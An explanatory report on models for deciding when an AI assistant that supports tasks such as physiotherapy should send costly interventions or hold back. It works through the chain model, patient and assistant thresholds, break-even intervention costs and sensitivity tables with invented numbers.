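# When an AI assistant should hold back because the person may leave anyway

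## What choice does the assistant face?

An AI assistant that supports a long effort, such as physiotherapy, a medication schedule or an online class, has to decide how much help to give a person who may give up before the end. At each step it can intervene or withhold, which means doing nothing. An intervention is an action that uses resources and is meant to change what the person does next, such as a well-timed message, a badge or a guided exercise in imagining life with a healed shoulder. Interventions are wasted if the person will leave anyway, but withholding is a mistake if a little more help would have carried them to the goal. Models of sequential decisions assign a value to each option, and in some of them the result is a simple cut-off, where the assistant should withhold when the person is far from the goal and help once they are close enough.

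Disengagement means that the person leaves the task or stops responding to the assistant, and it is very common in exercise programmes. In *Sensorimotor Stabilization Exercises With and Without Behavioral Treatment in Low Back Pain*, Engel, Niederer and colleagues (2025) gave 442 people a 12-week programme, with three weeks in a clinic under a therapist and nine weeks at home. By week 3, 10 per cent had stopped training. This rose to about 30 per cent after the first week at home, and to half by week 12. Those who were still training did more than 80 per cent of their scheduled sessions, so more training was lost to people leaving than to people skipping sessions. About half of the 442 also received behavioural modules, but they left at the same rate as the rest. *Predictors of dropping out from a home tele-exercise programme* reports a similar dropout rate for an eight-week online programme,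 which 53.8 per cent of 760 participants left.

### A single decision

In the simplest version of the problem, the assistant makes a single decision and has no later interactions to consider. Eric Horvitz worked out this version in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) for LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could then either open the calendar and fill in an appointment or do nothing.

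Write p for the probability that the person wants the help. Let a be the gain from helping someone who wants it, compared with leaving them to do the job by hand. Let b be the loss from helping someone who does not want it, compared with leaving them in peace. On average, helping beats doing nothing by pa − (1 − p)b. That quantity is positive exactly when p exceeds

p* = b / (a + b).

Suppose LookOut saves the user 40 seconds when an appointment is wanted and wastes 10 seconds when it is not. Then p* = 10/50 = 0.2, so a one-in-five chance is enough to justify opening the calendar. If the user is concentrating on other work and an unwanted interruption wastes 60 seconds, p* rises to 60/100 = 0.6. Horvitz discusses this kind of shift and also the opposite one, where a user in a hurry loses more if the help doesn't appear, which raises a and lowers the threshold.

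Horvitz adds the option of asking first. A question usually does less harm than an unwanted action but helps less than a wanted one, so the assistant needs two thresholds instead of one. Suppose asking reduces the gain to 30 seconds and a needless question wastes 2 seconds. LookOut should then do nothing when p is below about 0.06, ask when p is between 0.06 and 0.44, and act without asking when p is higher.

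All of this assumes that the gain and the loss arrive immediately. Once LookOut has put the appointment in the calendar, the user has the benefit even if they never open the program again.

### Why one day at a time is not enough

Suppose a patient is recovering from a shoulder injury and has an app that can prompt her to exercise. She clearly wants a working shoulder, but a single session does almost nothing for the joint, and she may stop using the app before the exercise helps.

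An example with invented numbers shows where the one-shot rule goes wrong. Suppose full recovery is worth 10 to the assistant, each prompt subtracts 3, and the patient exercises only on days when the app prompts her. If the assistant counts only the gain that today's session produces today, it will never send a prompt. If it credits today's session with the whole recovery, it will always send one, even when she is five sessions away and the prompts will subtract 15 in total. When she is two sessions away, prompting is right, because the two prompts subtract 6 and recovery adds 10, but only if the app also prompts her tomorrow. If she quits overnight, the assistant loses 3 and gains nothing. The gain a therefore depends on what the assistant will do on later days and on whether the patient stays, so a designer can no longer set it beforehand.

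Looking one step ahead is nearly good enough in some settings. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) studies an assistant that does not know the person's goal. In its running example, someone walks through a building to fetch something, and the assistant opens doors along the way. The short-sighted policy offers the help the person is most likely to accept right now. Every refusal removes at least half of the remaining probability over goals, so with eight equally likely goals the assistant should expect no more than three refusals. That is close to the best any assistant could do without being told the goal. But the proof assumes that the person does well unaided and accepts good help, and that wrong help carries no penalty. The shoulder patient stops exercising when nobody prompts her, and the app incurs a penalty for every prompt, whether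 or not it works.

The value of planning ahead seems to vary from person to person. In *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026) model patients whose willingness to follow advice later changes with both today's recommendation and whether they follow it. They simulated patients using data from a trial on sitting too long at work. Short-sighted rules worked well enough for some types of patient, but planning clearly helped others. In the worst cases, the planning algorithm's regret (its shortfall against the best possible plan) was two to three times lower than that of the next-best method.

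The standard tool for problems of this kind is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states a situation can be in, the actions available in each state, the chance that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards or penalties along the way. "Markov" means that these chances are assumed to depend only on the present state and action. For example, a patient who has recovered to half strength and one who has declined to it have the same chances of improving, given the same action.

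A policy is a rule that fixes an action for every state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the decision-maker can expect from that state onwards by following the policy, and the best policy is the one with the highest value. Later rewards usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1. With daily steps and γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three days away is worth 7.29 today. With γ = 0.1 it is worth 0.01, so a low γ is one way to describe a person who gives little weight to the future.

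Finally, the textbook chapter *Planning with Uncertainty* defines a stopping or absorbing state as one in which no action has any effect. Having reached the goal can be such a state, and so can having quit.

### The chain model

Nofshin, Swaroop and three colleagues, all at Harvard, proposed the central model for this subject in *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (2024). They had in mind tasks that take sustained effort with little immediate reward, such as physiotherapy, scheduled medication and online courses. This report refers to their "chainworld" model as the chain model.

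Progress runs along a line of states from s_0, no progress, to s_N, the goal. For the patient, these states are levels of shoulder strength, and with five steps, s_5 is full recovery. There is also a separate state for having quit. Both s_5 and the quit state are absorbing, which means that a patient who fully recovers or deletes the app stays in that state.

Each day she exercises or skips. If she exercises, she moves up one level with probability p_g and otherwise stays where she is. If she skips, she may slip back a level, with probability p_l, or quit altogether, with probability p_d. These chances are the same all along the chain except at s_0, where she has no progress left to lose and quits with probability p_d0, which is at least as high as p_d. With invented values of p_g = 0.5, p_l = 0.2, p_d = 0.1 and p_d0 = 0.3, one day looks like this:

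| What she does today | Up a level | Same level | Down a level | Quits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Skips, at s_1 to s_4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Skips, at s_0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |

Say she is at s_2. If she exercises every day, she needs six sessions on average to reach the goal. If she skips every day, she will certainly quit eventually. With these numbers, that takes about seven days on average, including any time she spends sliding back to s_0.

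The zero at the end of the first row means that, in the chain model, a person can quit only on a day when they skip exercise. An assistant that gets the patient to exercise today therefore removes all risk of losing her today, and no message, however tiresome, can make her leave.

The patient plans for herself, based on her own rewards. Sessions are a burden, slipping back is unpleasant, and recovery is worth a lot to her. Nofshin and colleagues also give quitting a positive reward, which one can read as the relief of being done with the exercises. In their simulations, the person's reward was between 5 and 15 for reaching the goal and between 0 and 1 for quitting, while each session carried a penalty of between 0.2 and 1. *Discovering User Types* (2023) accordingly groups the chain with other problems in which a person chooses between a small reward soon and a bigger one later.

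In the model, she knows the true odds of progress and of slipping back, and each day she picks the action with the higher value to her. If she still fails to recover, the cause is her discount factor or how heavily the burden weighs on her. With γ at 0.1, even a large reward five steps away counts for almost nothing beside the discomfort of today's session. Giving up is then the best plan from her point of view, though it defeats the goal she set herself.

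The assistant sees her level of strength and whether she exercised last time, and it has three options. It can hold back. It can raise her discount factor for the day, for instance by guiding her to imagine future events as if they were happening now. Or it can reduce the burden with a badge, an encouraging message or cash. It cannot do the exercises for her, so an intervention can work only by shifting her own comparison between going on and giving up.

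The model assumes that the effect of the assistant's help lasts one step. If the app makes a patient far-sighted on Monday, she is as short-sighted as ever on Tuesday, and helping her again incurs another penalty. An earlier paper by the same group, *Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2022), described the strongest effects of app messages as immediate and passing. The assumption keeps the mathematics simple because the assistant doesn't have to keep track of past help. It also means that the assistant can't use intensive help in the first week to build a habit that continues without it.

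The assistant gains G, the goal reward, when the patient recovers. It loses D, the disengagement penalty, when she quits, and it incurs the intervention cost c each time it steps in. Its own discount factor makes an early recovery better than a late one. Both benefit if the shoulder heals, but their interests differ over quitting, which may please her but always counts against the assistant. Nofshin and colleagues see a danger of manipulation in this. They restrict the method to people who already have a long-term goal, and the assistant must not change that goal.

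The assistant has a reason to consider holding back because each message subtracts c from its reward. An earlier model by Shin and colleagues had the same physiotherapy story and the same two absorbing states, but no slipping back. Its assistant earned 1 whenever the person exercised, lost 1 whenever the person did not, and lost nothing by sending messages, so it never had a reason to withhold a message that would work. When each message reduces the reward and the large gains and losses come when the person reaches the goal or quits, the assistant may do better to let someone go whom it could have helped. How often that happens depends on the values chosen. In the 2024 simulations, the assistant gained 1 when the person reached the goal, lost 50 when the person quit, lost 1 for each intervention, and lost 0.5 for each step without one, so losing the person far outweighed everything else.

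Nofshin and colleagues call their chains "not psychologically verified" and leave tests with real users to future work. They also list several simplifications. The modelled person never gets used to repeated prompts, as real people do, and learns nothing. Discounting is exponential, with the same factor for every step of delay, although behavioural research also describes people whose impatience is sharpest for the nearest delays. *Prompting the Unknown* (2024) later reuses the physiotherapy chain, with one language model playing the app and another the patient. It drops the one-step assumption by letting the patient's discount factor and chances of progress and quitting change after each message, but because the patient is simulated, it cannot show whether people behave like the chain.

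## When can help change what the person does?

In the chain model, whether an intervention works depends on the value the patient herself places on exercising every day until she recovers and on skipping every day until she quits. Nofshin and colleagues derive a formula for each value.

The worked example from here on has six steps, so s_6 is full recovery and s_5 is one level below. A session moves the patient up a level with probability p_g = 0.8. If she skips a session, she quits that day with probability 0.3, whatever her level (p_d = p_d0 = 0.3), and she never slips back a level (p_l = 0). Her discount factor γ is 0.8. Recovery is worth 10 to her, quitting is worth 1, and each session has a burden of 3.

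### The value of going on

Write r_g for what recovery is worth to her and r_b for the burden, which is a negative number. Suppose she is at s_5 and means to exercise until she recovers. Today she bears the burden. Tomorrow she has either recovered, with probability p_g, or is still at s_5 with the same plan. If V is the value of being at s_5 with that plan, then

V = r_b + γ[p_g r_g + (1 − p_g)V].

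V stands on both sides because an unlucky day leaves her where she started. Solving for it gives

V = (r_b + γ p_g r_g) / z, where z = 1 − γ(1 − p_g).

In the example z is 0.84, and V is (−3 + 6.4)/0.84, or about 4.05.

The same steps give the value at s_4, with the value of s_5 in place of r_g, and so on down the chain. Each extra level multiplies the value of recovery by q = γp_g/z and adds another stretch of sessions. The factor q is what a reward of 1, due on the day she next moves up, is worth to her now. Here it is 0.762. For a patient at level n of a chain with N steps, the result is

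V_go(s_n) = r_g q^(N−n) + r_b (1 − q^(N−n)) / (1 − γ).

This is equation 4 in the 2024 paper. The first term is the value of recovery, reduced once for each level still to climb. The second is the total burden of the remaining sessions, with later ones counting for less. At s_4 the first term is 5.80 and the second subtracts 6.29, so continuing is worth −0.49 to her.

### The value of drifting

Now suppose she skips every day. Let r_d be what quitting is worth to her and r_l the unpleasantness of losing a level, again a negative number. At s_0 she simply waits until she quits, which is worth

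V_drift(s_0) = γ p_d0 r_d / (1 − γ(1 − p_d0)).

Higher up she may quit directly or slip down a level first. With u = 1 − γ(1 − p_d − p_l) and w = γp_l/u, equation 5 of the paper comes to

V_drift(s_n) = w^n V_drift(s_0) + (1 − w^n)(γp_d r_d + p_l r_l) / (1 − γ(1 − p_d)).

The weight w^n applies to the case where she slides all the way to s_0 before quitting, and it shrinks as that slide gets longer. In the example she never slips, so w is 0 and drifting is worth 0.24/0.44, or about 0.55, at every level. This is less than the full value of 1 because she usually takes a few days to quit.

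### The human threshold

The value of going on rises with every level she gains, because fewer sessions remain before she recovers. The value of drifting never rises as she climbs, because a patient higher up has more progress to lose on the way down and, by assumption, people quit at least as readily at s_0 as elsewhere. Going on therefore becomes more valuable relative to drifting at each level, so the difference between the two values can change sign only once.

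Mixing the two plans doesn't help her either. Taking a day off above the crossing point leaves her no closer to recovery, and a single session below it is a burden that doesn't lead to more sessions. So she prefers to skip exercise up to and including a certain state, called her human threshold, and to exercise beyond it.

The table shows both values at each level, first with the full burden of 3 and then with help that cuts it to 0.45. The last column shows the largest burden at which she would still exercise, found by setting the two values equal.

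| Level | Going on, burden 3 | Going on, burden 0.45 | Drifting | Heaviest burden she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s_0 | −10.11 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| s_1 | −8.58 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| s_2 | −6.58 | 1.88 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| s_3 | −3.94 | 3.17 | 0.55 | 1.39 |
| s_4 | −0.49 | 4.86 | 0.55 | 2.51 |
| s_5 | 4.05 | 7.08 | 0.55 | 5.94 |

Without help, she exercises only at s_5, so her threshold is s_4. With help, she exercises from s_1 onwards, so her threshold is s_0. At s_0 she skips even the lighter session, because 0.15 is less than 0.55.

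### Moving the threshold with a lighter burden

The last column also shows how much relief each level requires. At s_4 the burden has to fall from 3 to about 2.5, while at s_1 it has to fall below 0.54. Weak help can fail at every level. In the 2024 simulations, an intervention reduced the burden by 0.4. The same reduction would leave this patient's burden at 2.6, just above what she accepts at s_4, so she would behave as before.

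Help lightens the modelled person's session for one day, but on that day she plans as if every remaining session would be just as light. If she understood that only today's session was lighter, help would get her to exercise at s_4 and nowhere else. At s_3 she would see one easy session followed by heavy ones she doesn't intend to do, so she would have no reason to start. If she correctly foresaw help at every level up to s_4 and a full burden at s_5, she would exercise from s_3. Help therefore works all the way from s_1 to s_4 only because the model assumes she doesn't anticipate what the app will do next. The rest of the example keeps that assumption.

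### Moving the threshold with more patience

The other kind of intervention raises her discount factor, γ. This puts more weight on recovery in equation 4, but also on the later sessions, and it puts more weight on the relief of quitting in equation 5. For this patient, raising γ from 0.8 to 0.9 is just enough to make her exercise at s_4, where continuing is now worth 0.84 and drifting is worth 0.73.

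Any more patience than that makes no further difference. From s_3 she needs 3.75 sessions on average, a total burden of 11.25 for a recovery worth 10, so even someone who did not discount the future at all would refuse to exercise there. Imagining the future cannot remove that burden. More patience does help a patient whose burden is 1 per session, who exercises from s_3 at γ = 0.8 and from s_1 at γ = 0.95.

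In their forerunner to the chain model, Shin and colleagues point out that a discount factor cannot go above 1, so when recovery is far enough away, even perfect patience may not be enough. Reducing burden has no such limit, because a patient who comes to enjoy the sessions will do them however far off recovery is. Shin and colleagues also computed the best interventions for several types of simulated user. For every type, the best approach far from the goal was to lighten the burden or make quitting less attractive, for instance with a streak that the user would lose. Closer to the goal, it was to raise patience or confidence.

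A user's confidence matters because users can misjudge their odds of making progress. For example, an underconfident user may put the chance at 0.1 when it is 0.6, and graphs of past progress might correct that. The 2024 model excludes this possibility by assuming that the person knows the true odds. The computed policies also assume that every intervention is as effective as it can be, which tends to overstate how much interventions help.

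There is decent evidence that how much people discount future rewards can change. *A fragile effect* (Duff, Olsen and colleagues, 2024) describes imagining specific future events as a reliable way to reduce discounting. Its three experiments tested whether recalling past events does the same, and the results were inconsistent. *Episodic future thinking modulates delay discounting in individuals with problematic substance use* (Chen, Wang and Fan, 2026), a review of work on substance use disorder, concludes that imagining the future reduces both discounting and substance use.

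But the people who discount most steeply may be the hardest to help this way. In *Scoping review of episodic future thinking and delay discounting*, which looked at Alzheimer's disease, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, Dubois, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn that a reduced capacity to imagine the future may weaken the intervention in groups that could otherwise benefit. In the chain model, these people would have a low γ that each intervention raises only slightly, possibly without changing the threshold at all.

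### Three regions and two proofs

The thresholds with and without help divide the chain into three regions. In the example, she skips at s_0 with or without help, help changes her choice from s_1 to s_4, and she doesn't need it at s_5. If the assistant has several kinds of help, the first region ends at the lowest threshold any of them can produce.

The assistant should withhold in the first and third regions. At any level in either region, the patient makes the same choice today whether or not the assistant sends a message, so the chances of being at each level tomorrow are also the same. Since a message has no effect after today, everything that follows is the same too under any fixed plan for later days. The only difference is the intervention cost, c, so withholding is better by exactly c.

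Nofshin and colleagues argue by contradiction. They suppose that an optimal policy intervenes in one of these regions, and show that this would require intervening to have a positive reward, but they have assumed its reward is negative. Their expression for the value of letting the person go is slightly wrong because it uses only p_d, although a person who slides down to s_0 quits there with probability p_d0. This error doesn't affect the argument, because the same expression appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels.

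The proof assumes that a message can affect tomorrow only through today's choice. If messages at s_0 gradually made the patient more willing to wait for benefits, an early message could help later even though she skipped that day's session, and the proof for the first region would fail. At s_5, a message that built a lasting habit would make no difference in this example, since she already exercises there and can only move up.

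In the middle region, intervening leads to a session that would not happen if the assistant held back, though the drawbacks of intervening may still outweigh the benefit.

### Two impatient people

The regions fall in very different places for different people. Nofshin and colleagues illustrate this with two people on a five-step chain who share a discount factor of 0.1 but have burdens of 2 and 0.3.

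| | s_0 | s_1 | s_2 | s_3 | s_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden 2 | withhold | withhold | withhold | withhold | raise patience |
| Burden 0.3 | lower burden | lower burden | either kind | either kind | withhold |

The assistant waits until the last step to help the heavily burdened person, and then tries to make them more patient. It lowers the other person's burden from the start and stops helping one step before the goal. The two people need opposite treatment at s_4, so a fixed rule such as "always help at the last step" would be wrong for one of them.

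The paper does not list the remaining values behind this illustration, but the same results follow if recovery is worth 10, quitting is worth almost nothing, every session succeeds, and the interventions have the sizes used in the simulations, raising the discount factor by 0.3 or lowering the burden by 0.4. Lowering the second person's burden of 0.3 by 0.4 makes each session slightly pleasant, so she exercises however far she is from recovery. Raising her discount factor to 0.4 works from s_2 but not from s_1, where recovery is four steps away and worth 0.26 to her, less than the 0.49 the sessions subtract. For the first person at s_4, lowering the burden by 0.4 is not enough, because it leaves a burden of 1.6 and recovery one step away is worth only 1 at the usual discount factor. Raising that factor to 0.4 works because it makes recovery worth 4, which exceeds the full burden of 2.

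This illustration also shows a small gap in the paper's definitions. The formal human threshold is never lower than s_0, so the person always skips at s_0 and help there is useless. Yet the assistant helps the second person at s_0. Allowing a threshold one place below s_0 fixes the gap, and the proofs above still hold.

An assistant can't tell which kind of help a person needs just from seeing her skip sessions. Nofshin (2025) points out in *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning* that someone who heavily discounts future rewards and someone who sees little value in the goal will both avoid working towards it. More patience could move the first person's threshold a long way but hardly move the second's.

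### Help that backfires

An intervention can also backfire. A badge might strike the patient as childish and make the session more of a chore, or a reminder of distant benefits might make those benefits seem further off. Nofshin and colleagues call this a negative effect world, and prove that the assistant's best policy in it is the same as in a chain where help has no effect.

Backfiring help moves the threshold towards the goal or, at best, leaves it unchanged, so no intervention can make the patient act at a level where she would otherwise skip. The middle region is therefore empty, and the assistant should never intervene. The paper's proof covers the case where both kinds of help backfire, but its definition also includes people for whom only one kind does. For them, the assistant uses only the other kind, as before, so the equivalence still holds but the assistant may still need to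 intervene.

The best policy is the same whether messages have no effect or add to the patient's burden, but the results may be very different if the assistant wrongly believes that its messages work. If they have no effect, each one wastes c. If each message instead doubles this patient's burden from 3 to 6, a message at s_5 stops her exercising, because the heaviest burden she accepts there is 5.94. She then has a 0.3 chance of quitting that day, even though she is one step from recovery and needed no help at that level. This harm is milder than that of help that wears down her engagement over time, because she is as willing as before on the next day without a message.

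### Do people have a single threshold?

The chain model's threshold has a counterpart in psychology, the goal-gradient effect, and Nofshin presents the model as a way to capture it. *Social information decreases giving in late-stage fundraising campaigns* traces the effect to Clark Hull, who observed in 1934 that rats run faster as they get closer to food. It also reports that people who rated songs on a website for a reward visited more often, and rated more songs per visit, as the reward got closer.

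One of its examples fits the chain less well. Customers bought coffee more often with a 12-stamp card that came with two stamps already on it than with an empty 10-stamp card, though both groups needed ten more stamps. In equation 4 only the number of steps remaining matters, so the two groups should have behaved alike. People seem to respond to the share of the task they have completed as well as to the number of steps left, so an app could change how near the goal feels without changing burden or patience.

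Motivation doesn't always rise steadily as people approach a goal. *Perceived Impact as the Underpinning Mechanism* discusses a "stuck in the middle" pattern alongside the goal gradient, and explains both by how much difference the next step seems to make. A patient who gets stuck in the middle might exercise unprompted at s_1 and s_5 but not at s_3, and no single threshold can describe that behavior. In the mental effort experiments in *Make or break*, participants sped up for about two trials and then slowed down as they approached the goal. But those experiments measured speed and accuracy within a run of trials, and a tired patient may slow down without giving up.

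Many studies find that people discount hyperbolically, so that a reward t days away is multiplied by 1/(1 + kt), where a higher k means more impatience. If the assistant assumes that such a person discounts exponentially, it may also misjudge her threshold, and then either withhold help she needs or give help she doesn't.

*When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) treats a missed intervention as the worse error and proposes an exponential discount factor, 1/(1 + k), that rules it out. This factor applies the first day's drop in value, which is the steepest, to every later day. For k = 0.25 it is 0.8, the discount factor in the running example. A person who discounts hyperbolically values a reward six days away at 0.40 of its full worth, while the exponential model values it at 0.26. An assistant using that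 model therefore underestimates how far she will go unaided, so it sends some unnecessary messages close to the goal but doesn't leave her alone where she needs help.

The proof assumes that there is no burden, that the result of every action is certain and that help can remove discounting entirely. But burden is what holds the example patient back. When Moore and colleagues relaxed these assumptions in simulations, the stand-in still missed few interventions and sent fewer unnecessary ones than an older approximation, exp(−k).

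Their simulated people still never reversed an earlier preference, though reversal is what one would most expect of a hyperbolic discounter. In the chain model, a patient who exercises unaided at one level will do so at every later level, so she never starts on her own and then gives up halfway. Akagi and Kurashima (2026), in *Delta Matters*, find the same for exponential discounters in a different model, where a person has a deadline and chooses how much work to do each day.

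They then add present bias, a factor β below 1 that multiplies everything after today. A person with present bias puts work off, plans to catch up later, and may abandon the task when the remaining work outweighs the reward. Whether this can happen depends on both β and the ordinary discount factor. For discount factors between 0.9 and 1, and a cost that rises with the fifth power of the day's work, their bounds put the critical β, below which abandonment becomes possible, between about 0.41 and 0.64. Published estimates of β run from about 0.5 to 0.9, so some real people may fall below the critical value. Someone like that may exercise unprompted today but not next week, so she could still quit if an assistant stopped helping because she seemed to need no help.

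## When is the help worth its cost?

In the running example, help changes what the patient does at four levels, s_1 to s_4. Helping may still not be worthwhile for the assistant, which has to intervene again each day until she can go on alone. Suppose the assistant gains G = 10 if she recovers, loses D = 5 if she quits, and loses the intervention cost c = 3 each time it intervenes. The assistant's discount factor, which γ denotes from here on, is 0.95, while hers is still 0.8. As before, she never slips back and is equally likely to quit at every level (p_l = 0 and p_d0 = p_d), which keeps the formulas short.

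### Steering her to the goal

The goal-reaching policy is the assistant's best plan among those that end in recovery. Here, the assistant intervenes every day she is at s_1 to s_4 and stops at s_5, because she exercises there without help. Each session moves her up a level with probability 0.8, so she spends an average of 1.25 days at each of the four levels, and the assistant loses c on each of those days.

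Let K be the expected cost of getting her through one level. The assistant loses c today. With probability 1 − p_g she is still there tomorrow and the same cost starts again, so

K = c + γ(1 − p_g)K, which gives K = c / (1 − γ(1 − p_g)).

In the example K is 3/0.81, or 3.70. The next level brings the same cost, but later. A gain or loss of 1 on the day she next moves up is worth

r = γp_g / (1 − γ(1 − p_g))

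today, which is 0.76/0.81, or 0.938. This is the assistant's version of the factor q in the patient's own calculation. If m levels still need help, the total cost is K(1 + r + … + r^(m−1)), which simplifies to c(1 − r^m)/(1 − γ). Recovery is N − n moves away, so the goal-reaching policy is worth

V_goal(s_n) = G r^(N−n) − c(1 − r^m)/(1 − γ).

At s_2, for instance, four moves remain and three levels need help. Recovery is worth 7.75 today and the interventions subtract 10.44, so the net value is −2.69.

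### Letting her go

The disengagement policy is the best plan among those that end with the patient quitting, and it spends nothing. She skips every day, and each day she quits with probability p_d. The same one-step reasoning gives

V_quit = −Dγp_d / (1 − γ(1 − p_d)).

In the example, this is −5 × 0.285/0.335, or −4.25. It is a little better than −5 because, on average, she takes just over three days to quit. The value is the same at every level from s_0 to s_4 because she never slips and her chance of quitting never changes.

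| Level | Interventions needed, on average | Goal-reaching policy | Letting her go | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s_1 | 5 | −6.23 | −4.25 | 2.56 |
| s_2 | 3.75 | −2.69 | −4.25 | 3.45 |
| s_3 | 2.5 | 1.08 | −4.25 | 5.23 |
| s_4 | 1.25 | 5.10 | −4.25 | 10.58 |

The assistant should let her go at s_1 and help her from s_2 onwards. Helping her at s_2 has a negative value, but giving up on her has an even lower one. A designer who only asked whether recovery outweighs the interventions would wrongly give up on her there.

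A difference of one level determines whether the patient recovers or quits. With help from s_2, she exercises every day, and in the chain model a person who exercises every day cannot quit, so she is certain to recover. At s_1, she skips every day and is certain to quit.

### The break-even cost

The last column of the table holds the break-even cost, the highest price per intervention at which steering her to the goal is still worthwhile. Setting the two values equal and solving for c gives

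c* = (1 − γ)[G r^(N−n) + Dγp_d / (1 − γ(1 − p_d))] / (1 − r^m).

The most each intervention may cost is the assistant's gain from steering her to the goal, divided by the expected number of interventions, with later ones counting for less. The gain includes both the recovery and the avoided penalty. At s_1 the gain is 11.53 and the discounted number of interventions is 4.50, so each one may cost up to 2.56. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) also treats costly help as a Markov decision process and arrives at a similar ratio, the gain in the chance of success divided by the added use of help. It gives failure a value of 0, so its ratio has no term for an avoided penalty.

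As the patient climbs, she gets closer to recovery and fewer levels remain where she needs help. The ratio's numerator grows and its denominator shrinks, so the break-even cost rises at every step. In this special case, then, if help is worthwhile at one level, it is worthwhile at every later level where she needs it.

Ignoring discounting gives a rough answer that can be worked out by hand. The gain is then G + D and the number of interventions is m/p_g, so the break-even cost is (G + D)p_g/m. In the example, this gives 3, 4, 6 and 12 for s_1 to s_4, somewhat above the exact figures.

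An assistant might also try to save money by taking a day off and resuming tomorrow. Suppose it withholds for one day at a level where it would otherwise help. With probability p_d she quits, and otherwise it is back where it was, so the pause is worth γ[(1 − p_d)V_goal − p_d D]. Subtracting this from V_goal leaves

(V_goal − V_quit)(1 − γ(1 − p_d)).

In this special case, pausing is therefore a mistake exactly when steering her to the goal is better than letting her leave. At s_4, pausing saves one intervention today but loses 3.13 overall.

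The formula doesn't include the cost of past interventions. If the assistant has already intervened six times at s_4 because the patient was unlucky with her sessions, the break-even cost for the seventh intervention is still 10.58. In the model, her chance of progress is known and constant, so a run of bad luck isn't evidence about her prospects.

### Theorem 5.4 as a rule

The assistant's threshold is the last state at which letting the person go is worth at least as much to the assistant as steering them to the goal. In the example it is s_1. Theorem 5.4 of the 2024 paper by Nofshin and colleagues combines it with the human thresholds, beyond which the person acts with or without help:

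- Withhold at every level up to the lowest human threshold that any kind of help can produce.
- Withhold at any further levels up to the assistant's threshold.
- Beyond both of those, intervene as long as the person would not act unaided, using the cheapest kind of help that works at that level.
- Withhold once the person acts unaided.

For the patient, the lowest human threshold with help is s_0, the assistant's threshold is s_1, and her threshold without help is s_4. The assistant therefore withholds help at s_0 and s_1, helps from s_2 to s_4, and withholds again at s_5. Nofshin and colleagues call this a three-window policy. They describe the first window as the levels where no intervention is strong enough, but their formula also includes levels like s_1, where help would work but isn't worth its cost. Levels s_0 and s_1 look identical to someone watching the app, but s_0 needs a stronger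 message and s_1 a less costly one.

The proof for the middle stretch starts from the fact that every episode ends either at the goal or with the person quitting. The assistant finds the best plan for each ending and picks the one with the higher value. The definition of the assistant's threshold already assumes that the difference between these two values changes sign only once. The break-even formula confirms this for a patient who never slips back, but in some other cases no single cut-off exists.

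When the assistant can give several kinds of help, the penalty for one kind can affect whether another is worthwhile. In the earlier example, raising the patient's discount factor to 0.9 was enough to make her exercise at s_4 but not at any lower state. Suppose the assistant's penalty for raising it through an exercise in imagination is 1, while the penalty for lightening her burden is still 3. The assistant should then use the imagination exercise at s_4. This also makes it just worthwhile to start helping at s_1, three levels earlier, because the whole course of help from there now subtracts 11.46 instead of 13.50, and the gain from steering her to the goal is 11.53. A designer who wants the assistant to help people further from the goal can therefore reduce the penalty for later help.

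### Changing one number at a time

The break-even costs don't depend on the intervention cost c, and the assistant helps at the levels where c is below the break-even cost. A higher c therefore makes it wait until fewer interventions remain. At c = 2.5 the assistant helps at all four levels, at c = 4 it starts at s_3, at c = 6 it helps only at s_4, and at c = 11 it never helps.

The next table varies the other numbers one at a time. The last column shows where help starts when c is 3.

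| Change | s_1 | s_2 | s_3 | s_4 | Help starts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 | 3.45 | 5.23 | 10.58 | s_2 |
| D = 0 | 1.62 | 2.23 | 3.45 | 7.13 | s_3 |
| D = 10 | 3.51 | 4.67 | 7.01 | 14.02 | s_1 |
| G = 5 | 1.75 | 2.34 | 3.50 | 7.01 | s_3 |
| G = 20 | 4.18 | 5.68 | 8.68 | 17.71 | s_1 |
| γ = 0.9 | 2.19 | 2.97 | 4.55 | 9.31 | s_3 |
| γ = 0.99 | 2.91 | 3.88 | 5.84 | 11.70 | s_2 |
| p_d = 0.05 | 2.16 | 2.93 | 4.47 | 9.10 | s_3 |
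| p_d = 0.6 | 2.64 | 3.55 | 5.37 | 10.85 | s_2 |

A larger disengagement penalty (D) makes it worse for the patient to quit, and a larger goal reward (G) makes recovery more valuable, so raising either makes help worthwhile earlier. Help at s_1 becomes worthwhile once D passes 7.3 or G passes 12.7. Far from the goal, an extra point of D counts for more than an extra point of G (0.85 against 0.73 at s_1), because a patient left alone quits in about three days, while recovery takes more than six. At s_4, recovery is close enough that an extra point of G counts for slightly more.

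The effect of the discount factor γ is harder to predict. An assistant that discounts the future less gives more weight to recovery and to the eventual penalty, but also to later interventions. In the example, recovery comes after the last intervention, so less discounting favours helping. Even with no discounting, though, the break-even cost at s_1 is exactly 3, and the rule settles ties by withholding. Less discounting can also favour withholding, as with a patient one level from the goal who is certain to quit on any day she skips and moves up after only one session in five. With G = 1 and D = 50, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the break-even cost from 12.8 to 10.5. This is because the penalty that help avoids is almost immediate, while the interventions continue for days and the higher γ gives more weight to the later ones.

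The chance of quitting has a surprisingly small effect. One might expect the assistant to concentrate on people who are likely to leave soon, and it does lean that way, but only because of discounting. A patient who skips every day will quit eventually whether p_d is 0.05 or 0.6. The lower value just delays the penalty, to about 20 days on average, and makes it count for less. At 0.05 the delay is long enough for the assistant to let her go at s_2. Without discounting p_d would drop out of the formula altogether. (Changing p_d also changes how the patient herself values drifting, but at these two values her thresholds stay where they were.)

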